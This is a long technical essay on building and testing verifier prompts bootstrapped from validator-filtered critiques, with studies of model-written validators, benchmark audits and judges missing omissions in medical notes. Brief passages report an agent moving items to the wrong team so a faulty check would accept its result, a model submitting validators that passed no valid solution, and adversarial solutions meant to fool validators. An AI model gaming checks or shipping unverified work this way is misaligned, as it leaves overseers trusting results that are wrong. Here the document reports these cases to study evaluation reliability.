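*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* summarizes older work on how exemplars influence a model. Tony Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favored the label most common among its exemplars. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) found that the mix of labels affected the output more than whether the exemplars were correct. Yao Lu and colleagues (2022) found that changing only the order of the exemplars could change accuracy by up to 30 points.

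If the same holds for verifiers, the verdict filter matters less than the balance between acceptances and rejections. Eight exemplars with one wrong verdict could work better than eight correct ones that are nearly all acceptances. But those experiments mostly used short examples with a label attached, and a model might copy an error from the steps of a long critique even if a wrong label wouldn't affect it. Corrupting the steps and the verdicts separately would show how much each kind of error matters.

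Longer prompts with more examples can also change which errors a judge makes without removing them. In an experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff with 600 answers, adding four examples and some extra instructions to a minimal prompt raised accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.8%. Based on the published shares, a typical judge made about 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections with the minimal prompt, and about 13 and 11 with the longest one. Developers who care mainly about false acceptances might still choose the long prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, but their judges could see the true answer, which makes the task much easier than checking a plan.

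#### Reasoning

Exemplars can lower accuracy if they show less reasoning than the model would do without them. In *MedUPS* (2026), which tested models on diagnosing uncommon medical cases, five exemplars that gave only the answer lowered accuracy for every open model and for both versions of a leading commercial model. The loss was largest for models that reasoned most without exemplars, and the suggested cause is that the exemplars encouraged short answers. Verifier exemplars that give only a verdict could have the same effect, which is another reason to keep them out of a bootstrapped prompt.

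Full critiques avoid this problem, but they have to contain the right reasons. Stechly and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's critiques did, using 300 Blocksworld plans that were wrong by design. Some contained an impossible action, some missed the goal and some were random. GPT-4 had to identify the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the unmet goals.

| Type of wrong plan | Rejected, out of 100 | Rejected for the right reason |
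|---|---|---|
| Impossible action | 70 | 8 |
| Misses the goal | 98 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 2 |

A filter that checked only the verdict would have kept all 268 rejections, though only 22 (about 8%) gave the right reason. Eight exemplars drawn from that pool would most likely include at most one sound critique. GPT-4 wrote these critiques without step-by-step checks, so 8% is far too low an estimate for the prompt Bohnet and colleagues used.

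### Testing a finished prompt

The eight exemplars are almost no evidence that a verifier works, because the filter kept only critiques whose verdicts matched VAL's. A verifier that guessed at random would also produce eight matching critiques after about 16 attempts.

Even eight matches on fresh, unselected plans would be weak evidence that a verifier is accurate. A verifier that is wrong 31% of the time would get all eight right about 5% of the time, so the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 31%. For *n* cases without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

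| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row matters because correct and wrong plans need separate counts. If four of the eight plans are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 53%.

#### A test on fixed plans

A better test removes the loop and gives every version of the verifier prompt the same plans. The developer collects these plans for problems that played no part in the bootstrapping and labels each one with VAL. Any difference in the verdicts then comes from the prompt or from randomness in the verifier. One plan per problem is best, because plans from the same run often share a mistake, so each extra one adds less information than a plan for a new problem would.

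The plans should come from the model that will write them in practice. They should include rejected plans from later rounds as well as first attempts, and plans that miss the goal as well as plans with an impossible action. A set of mostly random plans would be too easy, as the table of GPT-4's rejections shows.

The zero-shot prompt, the seed alone and the eight exemplars are each worth testing. The zero-shot prompt is the essential baseline because it takes no effort to make. Since sets of exemplars can differ a lot, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends testing at least four draws and reporting the average and spread of the results.

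#### Both error rates, with intervals

The same experiments show why the share of accepted answers is a poor measure. With one balanced set of exemplars, the judge accepted 55.5% of 200 answers and the human consensus accepted 56.5%, yet the judge was wrong on 41% of the answers. The acceptance rates were close because the judge accepted 40 answers that the humans rejected and rejected 42 that they accepted, so the two kinds of error almost canceled out.

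Each error rate also needs a confidence interval. In the example with 100 plans, the 95% interval is about 8% to 26% for the false acceptance rate of 15%, and about 1% to 17% for the false rejection rate of 5%. If a verifier accepts 20 of 400 wrong plans, the interval for its false acceptance rate is 3% to 8%, which is narrow enough for many decisions. VAL can label thousands of plans with little compute, so most of the compute goes to running the verifier.

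#### Comparing two prompts

Suppose the zero-shot prompt accepts 60 of 500 wrong plans and the bootstrapped prompt accepts 45. If we treat these as separate samples, the difference between 12% and 9% is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Checking how many of the same wrong plans both prompts accept gives a clearer answer.

| | Bootstrapped prompt accepts | Bootstrapped prompt rejects |
|---|---|---|
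| Zero-shot prompt accepts | 35 | 25 |
| Zero-shot prompt rejects | 10 | 430 |

The two prompts give different verdicts on 35 plans, and the bootstrapped prompt is right on 25 of them. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time, according to McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the prompts differ. The developer should repeat the test on correct plans, since the bootstrapped prompt may just reject more plans, whether or not they are correct.

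The test can compare two models in the same way. In *MedUPS*, a DeepSeek model and GPT-5.6 judged the same 500 diagnoses with an identical prompt. GPT-5.6 rejected 75 that the DeepSeek model accepted, and accepted 29 that the DeepSeek model rejected. The measured accuracy of the system under test was therefore 67.2% with the DeepSeek judge and 58.0% with GPT-5.6. This nine-point gap is larger than any effect the Blocksworld exemplars could plausibly have had, so a developer should choose the model before working on exemplars.

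The more prompts a developer tests, the larger a gain must be to count as significant, because one prompt may look better by luck. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made 20 comparisons between prompting methods on the same 40 tasks. The best result was for GPT-4o, which gained 20 points when it reasoned before planning. It solved nine tasks it had otherwise failed and failed one it had otherwise solved. That gain is significant on its own (*p* = 0.02), but not after correcting for 20 comparisons, which required a gain of at least 25 points. A developer who compares several sets of exemplars on 40 plans will face the same problem, and would do better to compare two or three sets on several hundred plans.

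## What happens when the validator is wrong?

The verdict filter works only if the external validator is right. If the validator rejects a correct answer, the filter drops critiques that call the answer correct and keeps those that report a nonexistent fault. If the validator accepts a wrong answer, the filter keeps critiques that miss the fault and drops those that identify it.

The risk is small with VAL, but for most other tasks a developer has to write the validator or ask a model to. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI customer-service agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. A model wrote a validator that listed the tools the agent could use but left out one for looking up past disputes. The task permits this lookup, which changes nothing, but the validator rejected all nine valid solutions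 because they included it. If a developer bootstrapped a verifier prompt with this validator, the surviving exemplars could teach the verifier that looking something up is an error.

### Validators written by models

The "verifiers" in VerifierBench are programs, not prompted models. For each of 222 tasks, a model gets the instruction and access to the environment where an agent would do the work, then writes a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. VerifierBench runs these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases. Just under a third are valid, including a reference solution for each task and variants that differ in format or method but still meet every requirement. The others contain ordinary errors or deliberate attempts to fool the validator.

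All 19 models wrote validators that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the validators accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with 67.4% of valid solutions accepted and 94.6% of invalid ones rejected. On average, the models' validators accepted 79% of valid solutions when the task was to call a software tool correctly, 40% when it was to change code, and 28% when it was to change the state of a system such as a customer database.

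Many of the validators rejected every solution to their task. Among the nine models that Yin and colleagues analyzed in more detail, such validators produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections. They also raise the measured share of invalid solutions rejected, since a program that rejects everything rejects those too. In one batch of GPT-6 Astra's validators, 75 out of 222 rejected every test case. The published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones.

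The models could test their validators before submitting them, but they had to write the test solutions themselves. Yin and colleagues examined 16 of GPT-6 Astra's validators that contained unjustified checks. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that the check allowed. One of these validators rejected any change to `__init__.py`, which the reference solution edits, but the model's test solution edited `query.py` instead and passed. For the other eight, including the credit-card validator, no valid test solution passed, and the model submitted the validator anyway. The researchers chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is. Labeled outputs, which AutoPyVerifier uses to revise its checks, could have exposed both problems.

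### How the errors reach the prompt

Suppose a developer has 100 valid and 100 invalid answers and a validator with GPT-6 Astra's average rates. The verifier reaches the right verdict, for sound reasons, on 90% of the answers, and its errors are independent of the validator's. The filter then sorts the 200 critiques as follows.

| Answer | Verdict of the critique | Validator accepts | Validator rejects |
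|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Correct | 60.7 kept | 29.3 dropped |
| Valid | Wrong | 6.7 dropped | 3.3 kept |
| Invalid | Correct | 0.5 kept | 9.5 dropped |
| Invalid | Wrong | 4.9 dropped | 85.1 kept |

About 3.7% of the 88 kept critiques that end in "wrong" concern valid answers. Across all 150 kept critiques, 97.5% have the right verdict, compared with 90% before filtering, so even this validator improves the pool. The larger problem is that two-thirds of the critiques the filter drops are sound, about 29 critiques of valid answers and 5 of invalid ones.

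#### Errors concentrated in a few tasks

Few tasks are close to this average. In four batches, GPT-6 Astra's validators accepted every valid solution for 123 to 135 of the 222 tasks, none for 69 to 76, and only some for 16 to 23. The filter would therefore lose almost no sound acceptances on most tasks, but would lose all of them on about a third.

If a validator rejects everything, only critiques that end in "wrong" survive, so no exemplar shows a correct answer passing. The share that invent a fault depends on how many of the answers were valid. For a verifier that is right 90% of the time, the shares are:

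| Valid answers | Kept critiques that invent a fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |

A better answering model makes this worse, because more of its answers are valid. Even in the first row, a random set of eight exemplars has a 57% chance of including at least one invented fault. Drawing exemplars from many tasks, each with its own validator, dilutes the damage from any one faulty validator, but a developer with one task and one validator gets either almost none of the damage or all of it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a similar effect in training, where a model gets no useful learning signal from a domain if the validator rejects every answer in it.

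Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. If one model writes both the validator and the critiques, it may misread the task the same way both times. Suppose the validator rejects every answer and the verifier, following the same mistaken rule, rejects 80 of the 100 valid answers. Then 47% of the surviving critiques describe a fault that doesn't exist. The filter also keeps 85% of all critiques, compared with 50% if the verifier did not share the mistake, so the validator looks more reliable even though it lets through more false critiques.

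### Judging answers and writing validators

A model can judge answers well and still write a poor validator. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on both tasks using 164 programming problems. When judging whether programs were correct, the models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. The unit tests they wrote rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones.

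Most of the bad tests contained wrong expected outputs. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote 164 sets of tests, of which 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution. The model usually chose useful inputs but miscalculated what a correct program should return for them.

Newer models had the same problem when they answered without reasoning first. Tests written by GPT-5.1 accepted 36% of correct programs, and tests written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, turning on reasoning raised the acceptance rate for Opus from 49% to 79% but did not help GPT-5.1.

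Better instructions help too, though they don't remove the imbalance. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a list of the evidence its validator would see, a library of domain-specific rules, and nine principles for writing validators. One principle is that each check should be as loose as it can be while still telling correct solutions from wrong ones. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the resulting validators accepted 45% of the reference solutions and rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing. Validators from seven other agent set-ups using the same model accepted 30% to 42% of the reference solutions.

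The principles mattered most on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Without them, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct solutions. Its agreement with the benchmark's own validators fell from 0.79 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An agent with no help scored 0.56. Giving a model more rules to check can therefore make its judgments less accurate if it has no guidance on which differences to ignore.

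#### Using a model as the validator

Models judge results better than they write validators, so a developer might use a model's verdicts instead of a validator program's. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on tasks in office software such as Slack and the project tracker Linear. DeepSeek Flash either wrote a program to check the results or inspected each result itself. The table covers 36 successful and 99 failed results on tasks that involve collections of items.

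| | Program | Model judging directly |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results accepted | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Failed results accepted | 3.5% | 31.7% |

In the example with 200 answers, the share of kept rejections that invent a fault would fall from 2.5% to 0.2% with the judge's rates, but the share of kept acceptances that overlook a fault would rise from 0.5% to 3.4%. This trade-off is bad for a verifier like the one in Blocksworld, whose most common error was already accepting wrong plans. Two models may also overlook the same fault, which would raise the real share of bad acceptances above 3.4%.

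The judge did better on results that agents had produced during normal work. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid results accepted and the share of failed results rejected, was 99% on these results, compared with 92% for the programs. The failed results in the table were made by deliberately changing successful ones, which may make them harder to spot. In a separate timing test, the median check took 0.6 seconds with a program and 21 seconds with the judge.

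Generated programs can also contain a value that is right only for the problem their author saw, which matters for bootstrapping because it runs one validator on many problems. Ning and colleagues describe two programs that stored the ID of a user named Elena. When the researchers changed the starting data so that the name belonged to someone else, both programs rejected every valid result. In another task, a program rejected a correct assignment to a team because it had stored the old team. The agent, told only that its work had not passed, moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the incorrect result. A wrong validator can therefore damage the answers as well as the exemplars if its verdicts also control revision.

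### Validators written by people

Human authors make similar mistakes. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 after confirming defects in the validators or answer keys. Of those 45, 35 were excluded because of a single bug in the code that read the test results, which counted skipped tests as passes.

Expert review does not catch everything either. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and three experts reviewed each task before the set was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In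 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

One of the flawed tasks is to change how a tool draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. The audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks it found, about 82 of them, make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

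A model can pass such tests if it has seen the answer during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If the validator used tests like these, the verdict filter would favor critiques that approve memorized answers and reject equally good alternatives. The verifier could then learn to look for details that the task never required.

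OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

#### Too strict or too lenient

In their work on Veritas, Zhang and colleagues found that human-written validators were more often too lenient than too strict. On τ²-bench, the validators for 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly altered value, and those for another 23 gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings, because the two audits were suited to finding different errors. OpenAI started from tasks that models failed, which is where overly strict tests would show up. Zhang and colleagues mostly took reference solutions, broke them and checked whether they still passed,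 which mainly reveals missing checks.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to audit the tests for 2,001 programming tasks and judged that 55% of the tasks had tests that reject correct fixes. It also found that at least 26% of 1,854 fixes that passed their tests were wrong. Overly strict tests affected 74% of the tasks that no model had solved, compared with 20% of the tasks that models sometimes solved. Tasks where the validator has never accepted an answer are therefore a good place to begin an audit.

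Programs that check only a final answer tend to be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by such programs were correct. Most of these differed from the answer key only in language, formatting or notation. Strictness also depends on settings, with four configurations accepting between 54% and 95% of the same set of equivalent answers.

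### Auditing a validator

Yin and colleagues screened their source validators with six checks, and Zhang and colleagues used a similar set. The table adapts the main checks to a Blocksworld validator.

| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good answer | A plan that a person has traced by hand | The validator rejects everything |
| Valid variant | The same plan with an extra, harmless move | The validator adds requirements |
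| Near miss | The same plan without its last action | The validator lacks a check |
| Repeated run | The same plan three times | Verdicts change by chance |
| Trivial baseline | A program that accepts every plan | The test set has no invalid plans |
| Mutation testing | The validator without its check that the hand is empty | No test plan breaks that rule alone |

The last two rows test the audit itself. A good set of test plans should expose a program that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference plan. In mutation testing, the developer removes one check from the validator and runs all the plans again. If no verdict changes, the test set cannot reveal that the check is missing, and the set needs another plan.

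A single known-good answer helps a lot because it exposes every validator that rejects everything. Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected the reference solution. This cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92%, depending on the model, to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the test sets. The low rate depended partly on where the programs came from. For one Qwen model's tests, it rose from 1% to 6% when the correct programs came from other model families, so valid variants should come from several sources.

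Developers can repair many of the discarded tests. Chen and colleagues ran the reference solution on each test's input and replaced wrong expected outputs with what it returned. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of usable test sets rose from 21% to 69%, and those sets still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The repair requires a working reference solution, which may not exist for a new task.

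Reading the validator's code is a weaker test than running it, because a missing case is hard to notice. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and had models review the lists. The models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions.

#### Reviewing disagreements

When a validator disagrees with the expected verdict, a person has to decide which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues damaged Terminal-Bench reference solutions by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. Careful review showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, so the tests were right to accept them. The other 10 passed because the tests were missing a check.

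Models can help with this review but may miss some problems. OpenAI had agents investigate suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249.

The critiques that the filter drops already form a list of disagreements between the verifier and the validator. The most informative are those that accept an answer the validator rejects. In the example with 200 answers, the filter drops about 39 of these, and the validator is wrong in 29 of them. A developer who read 20 would find about 15 validator errors, enough to reveal a problem before any exemplar goes into the prompt. This review cannot find mistakes that the verifier and the validator share, so the developer should also compare some of the kept critiques with the original task description.

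## Does the prompt work on cases the validator cannot check?

VAL can check any Blocksworld plan, so a verifier is mainly useful for answers that VAL cannot read, where the verifier's error rates are unknown. The hope behind bootstrapping is that a verifier with low false acceptance and false rejection rates on cases a program can check will have similar rates on other cases.

How likely this is depends on how far the new cases are from the old ones.

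| Change | Example | What can still label the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the same kind | Plans for twelve blocks, with exemplars for three to seven | VAL |
| The same task in ordinary language | An email asking someone to restack boxes in a storeroom | VAL, if someone also writes the problem in PDDL |
| Criteria that no program covers | Whether a holiday plan would tire a small child | People |

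Developers can measure error rates on harder Blocksworld problems, because VAL checks long plans as well as short ones. They should, because errors add up over a long plan. At the 98% accuracy per action assumed earlier, a critique would get through a forty-action plan without a mistake only 45% of the time. Error rates are harder to measure in mathematics, because a proof checker can't help until someone has written a formal proof.

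### Evidence from trained verifiers

The strongest evidence for transfer to ordinary language comes from two projects that used formal tools to label training data. Both trained the verifier on thousands of examples, so their results may not hold for a prompt with eight examples.

#### FoVer

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called FoVer. They had small language models solve logic problems and write formal proofs about grade-school mathematics. Z3, which tests whether logical formulas can be true together, labeled each step in the logic solutions as correct or wrong, and the proof checker Isabelle did the same for the proofs. This produced 40,000 labeled steps, of which half were wrong steps.

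Suppose a problem states that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C. A model correctly derives B from the first two facts, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C follows from the problem, but the model cited the wrong rule for this step. Z3 searches for a case where the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false, and finds one where A and B are true and C is false. The step therefore gets the label "incorrect".

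The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict these labels, then tested them on 12 sets of reasoning problems in ordinary language. For each problem, the verifier scored seven solutions and picked the one whose weakest step had the highest score. The table shows how often that solution was correct.

| Type of problem | Llama, before and after training | Qwen, before and after training |
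|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9%, 50.6% | 54.2%, 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0%, 54.7% | 64.8%, 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8%, 55.6% | 58.4%, 58.4% |
| General knowledge without mathematics | 56.8%, 54.8% | 58.0%, 60.4% |
| Word puzzles about times, objects and sorting | 74.0%, 80.0% | 69.7%, 70.7% |

The Llama verifier improved most on two kinds of problem that were unlike its training data. The Qwen verifier barely changed on the last three rows, and none of those changes were statistically significant.

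Judging single steps gave clearer results. On ProcessBench, the test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the chance that the verifier scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. The gains were 7 to 12 points on each of the benchmark's four parts, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems. The mathematics in the training data was at grade-school level, so these gains are also good evidence of transfer to harder problems.

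Kamoi and colleagues warn that verifiers trained on formal labels can become too strict about steps that most people would accept. For example, the trained Llama verifier lowered its score for a step that harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

#### LeanPRM

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used the proof checker Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. They built the training data as follows:

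1. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence of ordinary mathematical prose and a matching piece of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so any mistakes are its own.
2. Lean checks the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure is in the mathematics or only in the code, and gets one attempt to repair the code. The researchers keep a failed proof only if this model blames the mathematics.
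4. The verifier trains on the prose and the labels, and never sees any Lean code.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 10,634 proofs, which contained about 152,000 labeled steps. They trained another copy, using the same method and number of updates, on PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps people had labeled. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

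| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Lean labels did better than human labels on four of the five benchmarks. One of those four is the project's own and comes from the same pipeline as the training data, so it is fairer to exclude it and count three out of four. On ProcessBench, Lean labels gave almost no improvement. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and its annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it made the solution invalid, while Lean rejects any gap. The practical benefit was also small when the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem.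 It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

Many of the "incorrect" labels may be wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 failing steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think Lean rejected most of these for formal reasons and the second model misclassified the failures. They did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so part of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

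#### What this means for prompts

Fable 5.1, given only a prompt, scored higher than both trained verifiers on every benchmark. A strong model can therefore judge informal proofs fairly well without being trained for the task. Neither project tested whether examples screened by a formal tool would help it further.

The evidence on prompts themselves is less encouraging. In the loop that Bohnet and colleagues tested, self-critique helped much less when the problems were in English than when they were in PDDL. These runs used no bootstrapped exemplars, and the model also wrote worse plans in English, so the gap can't be attributed to the verifier alone. Still, error rates measured in PDDL may not hold in English.

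The pairing in LeanPRM suggests a way to test the prompt on English descriptions, which VAL cannot check. A model could write each action in both English and PDDL, so that VAL judges the PDDL while the verifier sees only the English. The same pairs would also provide English examples with checked verdicts. Someone would have to confirm that the two versions match, and the English would probably be tidier than what people write in emails.

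### What one seed leaves out

The rules of Blocksworld determine what a critique has to check. In most other tasks, the person who writes the seed decides this. A seed for holiday plans might check the dates, then the budget, then the travel times, with one sentence on each. The critiques the model generates will tend to have the same criteria, order and level of detail.

The verdict filter can't reveal a criterion that the validator doesn't test, and it can remove critiques that apply one. Suppose the validator checks only dates and budget, and a plan satisfies both but books a hotel without a lift for a traveler who uses a wheelchair. The filter drops a critique that rejects the plan for this reason, because the validator accepts the plan, while a critique that overlooks the missing lift and accepts the plan can become an exemplar.

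Testing the finished prompt against the same validator does not measure how often it misses faults the validator cannot check. For example, the measured false acceptance rate could be 15%, while half of the faulty plans in real use have only faults that the validator ignores. If the verifier rejects one in four of those plans, its real false acceptance rate would be 45%.

#### Criteria drift

The seed's author may not know all the criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners build checks for a prompt that extracts the names of well-known people and things from tweets. A tool suggested criteria, the practitioners graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades.

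Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

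Participants also understood the same words differently. All of them had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same program, which checked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. The study was small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes per person, but the problem is probably worse for tasks with vaguer standards.

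The Honeycomb expert's inconsistency about borderline cases is a similar problem, and models have the same trouble deciding how much a fault matters. In a 2026 experiment on medical notes, two models graded the importance of the same 171 details and agreed little more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66 on a larger set.

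It therefore makes sense to read a batch of real outputs before writing the seed. One of the nine practitioners suggested at least 20 outputs. If the criteria change later, the developer can edit the seed and run the bootstrapping again, which takes little work because the model writes the other critiques.

### Omissions in medical notes

The medical experiment also shows how a judge can fail on a criterion that the prompt states. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note has an added or altered statement.

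A GPT model judged each note alongside the transcript, using eight versions of a prompt. The versions varied in whether they asked about completeness, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. For added or altered statements, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, it scored lower in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

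In practice the judge sees only one note, and the results were worse in that setting. The best scoring prompt flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness raised the rate to about 40% for notes with an omission, but also to 32% for complete ones. The instruction mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they were complete.

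#### Rewriting the prompt

The researchers then tried an automatic prompt optimizer, in which one model reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites its instructions. One of the prompts they optimized was for checking whether a note contains each fact on a list. The winning version lengthened it from 564 to 3,183 characters and added instructions to preserve doses, negations and degrees of certainty, which seems like good advice.

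On the 48 omissions that the optimizer used to compare candidates, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 79.2% to 84.4%. This was weak evidence of improvement, since the new prompt did better on eight pairs and worse on three (*p* = 0.23). On 131 new omissions, the share fell from 80.1% to 77.9% (95% interval for the change, −7.4 to +2.7 points). The same optimizer also failed to improve a prompt that judges the whole note at once.

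These searches ran every candidate prompt without a reasoning budget, so the judge could not think before it answered. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one. That prompt performed close to chance without reasoning, but with reasoning it was the best detector in the experiment.

#### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues built a second detector on the same principle. One model call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

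| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring prompt for the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% | not given here |
| Separate calls to list and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

An omission leaves no text for the judge to flag, but with a list of facts, the judge can look for what is missing. Giving the list to the whole-note judge, which still gave one overall score, raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly only from 57% to 63%. Having it give a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 79%.

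Averaging those verdicts into one score would lose much of the gain, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions as a threshold on the average.

In Blocksworld, the PDDL goal already provides this kind of list, since it names every fact that must be true at the end. A plan that misses the goal has left out something on that list. For a task without such a list, the seed should probably first work out what a good answer must contain, using only the request, before looking at the answer.

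Both methods still missed most omissions. When the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note, they caught only 0 and 4 of 57 cases. The method with separate calls was also worse than the ordinary judges at spotting added or altered statements, since these don't make any listed fact disappear, so it would need a second judge beside it.

#### From test notes to real ones

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of the hope behind bootstrapping, because only the source of the notes changed, not the task or the criterion. False alarms rose from 2.7% to 22.4% for the separate calls and from 6.2% to 44.2% for the single prompt. Detection also rose, to 51.7% for the separate calls and 85.1% for the single prompt.

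Real notes leave out more facts throughout, so a threshold that suited nearly complete notes was too sensitive. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The method still worked to some extent, but the error rates from the test set did not predict those on real notes.

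### Mistakes shared by the writer and the judge

A model that misunderstands a rule may make a mistake in a plan and then approve the plan. The verdict filter drops critiques that wrongly approve a plan during bootstrapping, but nothing catches them in a domain without a validator.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured how often ten models agree with themselves. Each model produced something meant to meet a stated condition, such as an example of a concept, and then judged whether it did. A separate dataset recorded how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.2 in self-agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

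The result is a correlation across only ten models (*p* = 0.036). For any single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict where that model would make mistakes. The correlation was also much weaker without the test in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The experiment never used one model to judge another, so it can't show that doing so would help.

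If a verifier accepts 90% of the model's answers in a new domain, that does not show that both are working. The same figure could come from a model that consistently makes a mistake and fails to detect it when verifying.

### What learning theory can promise

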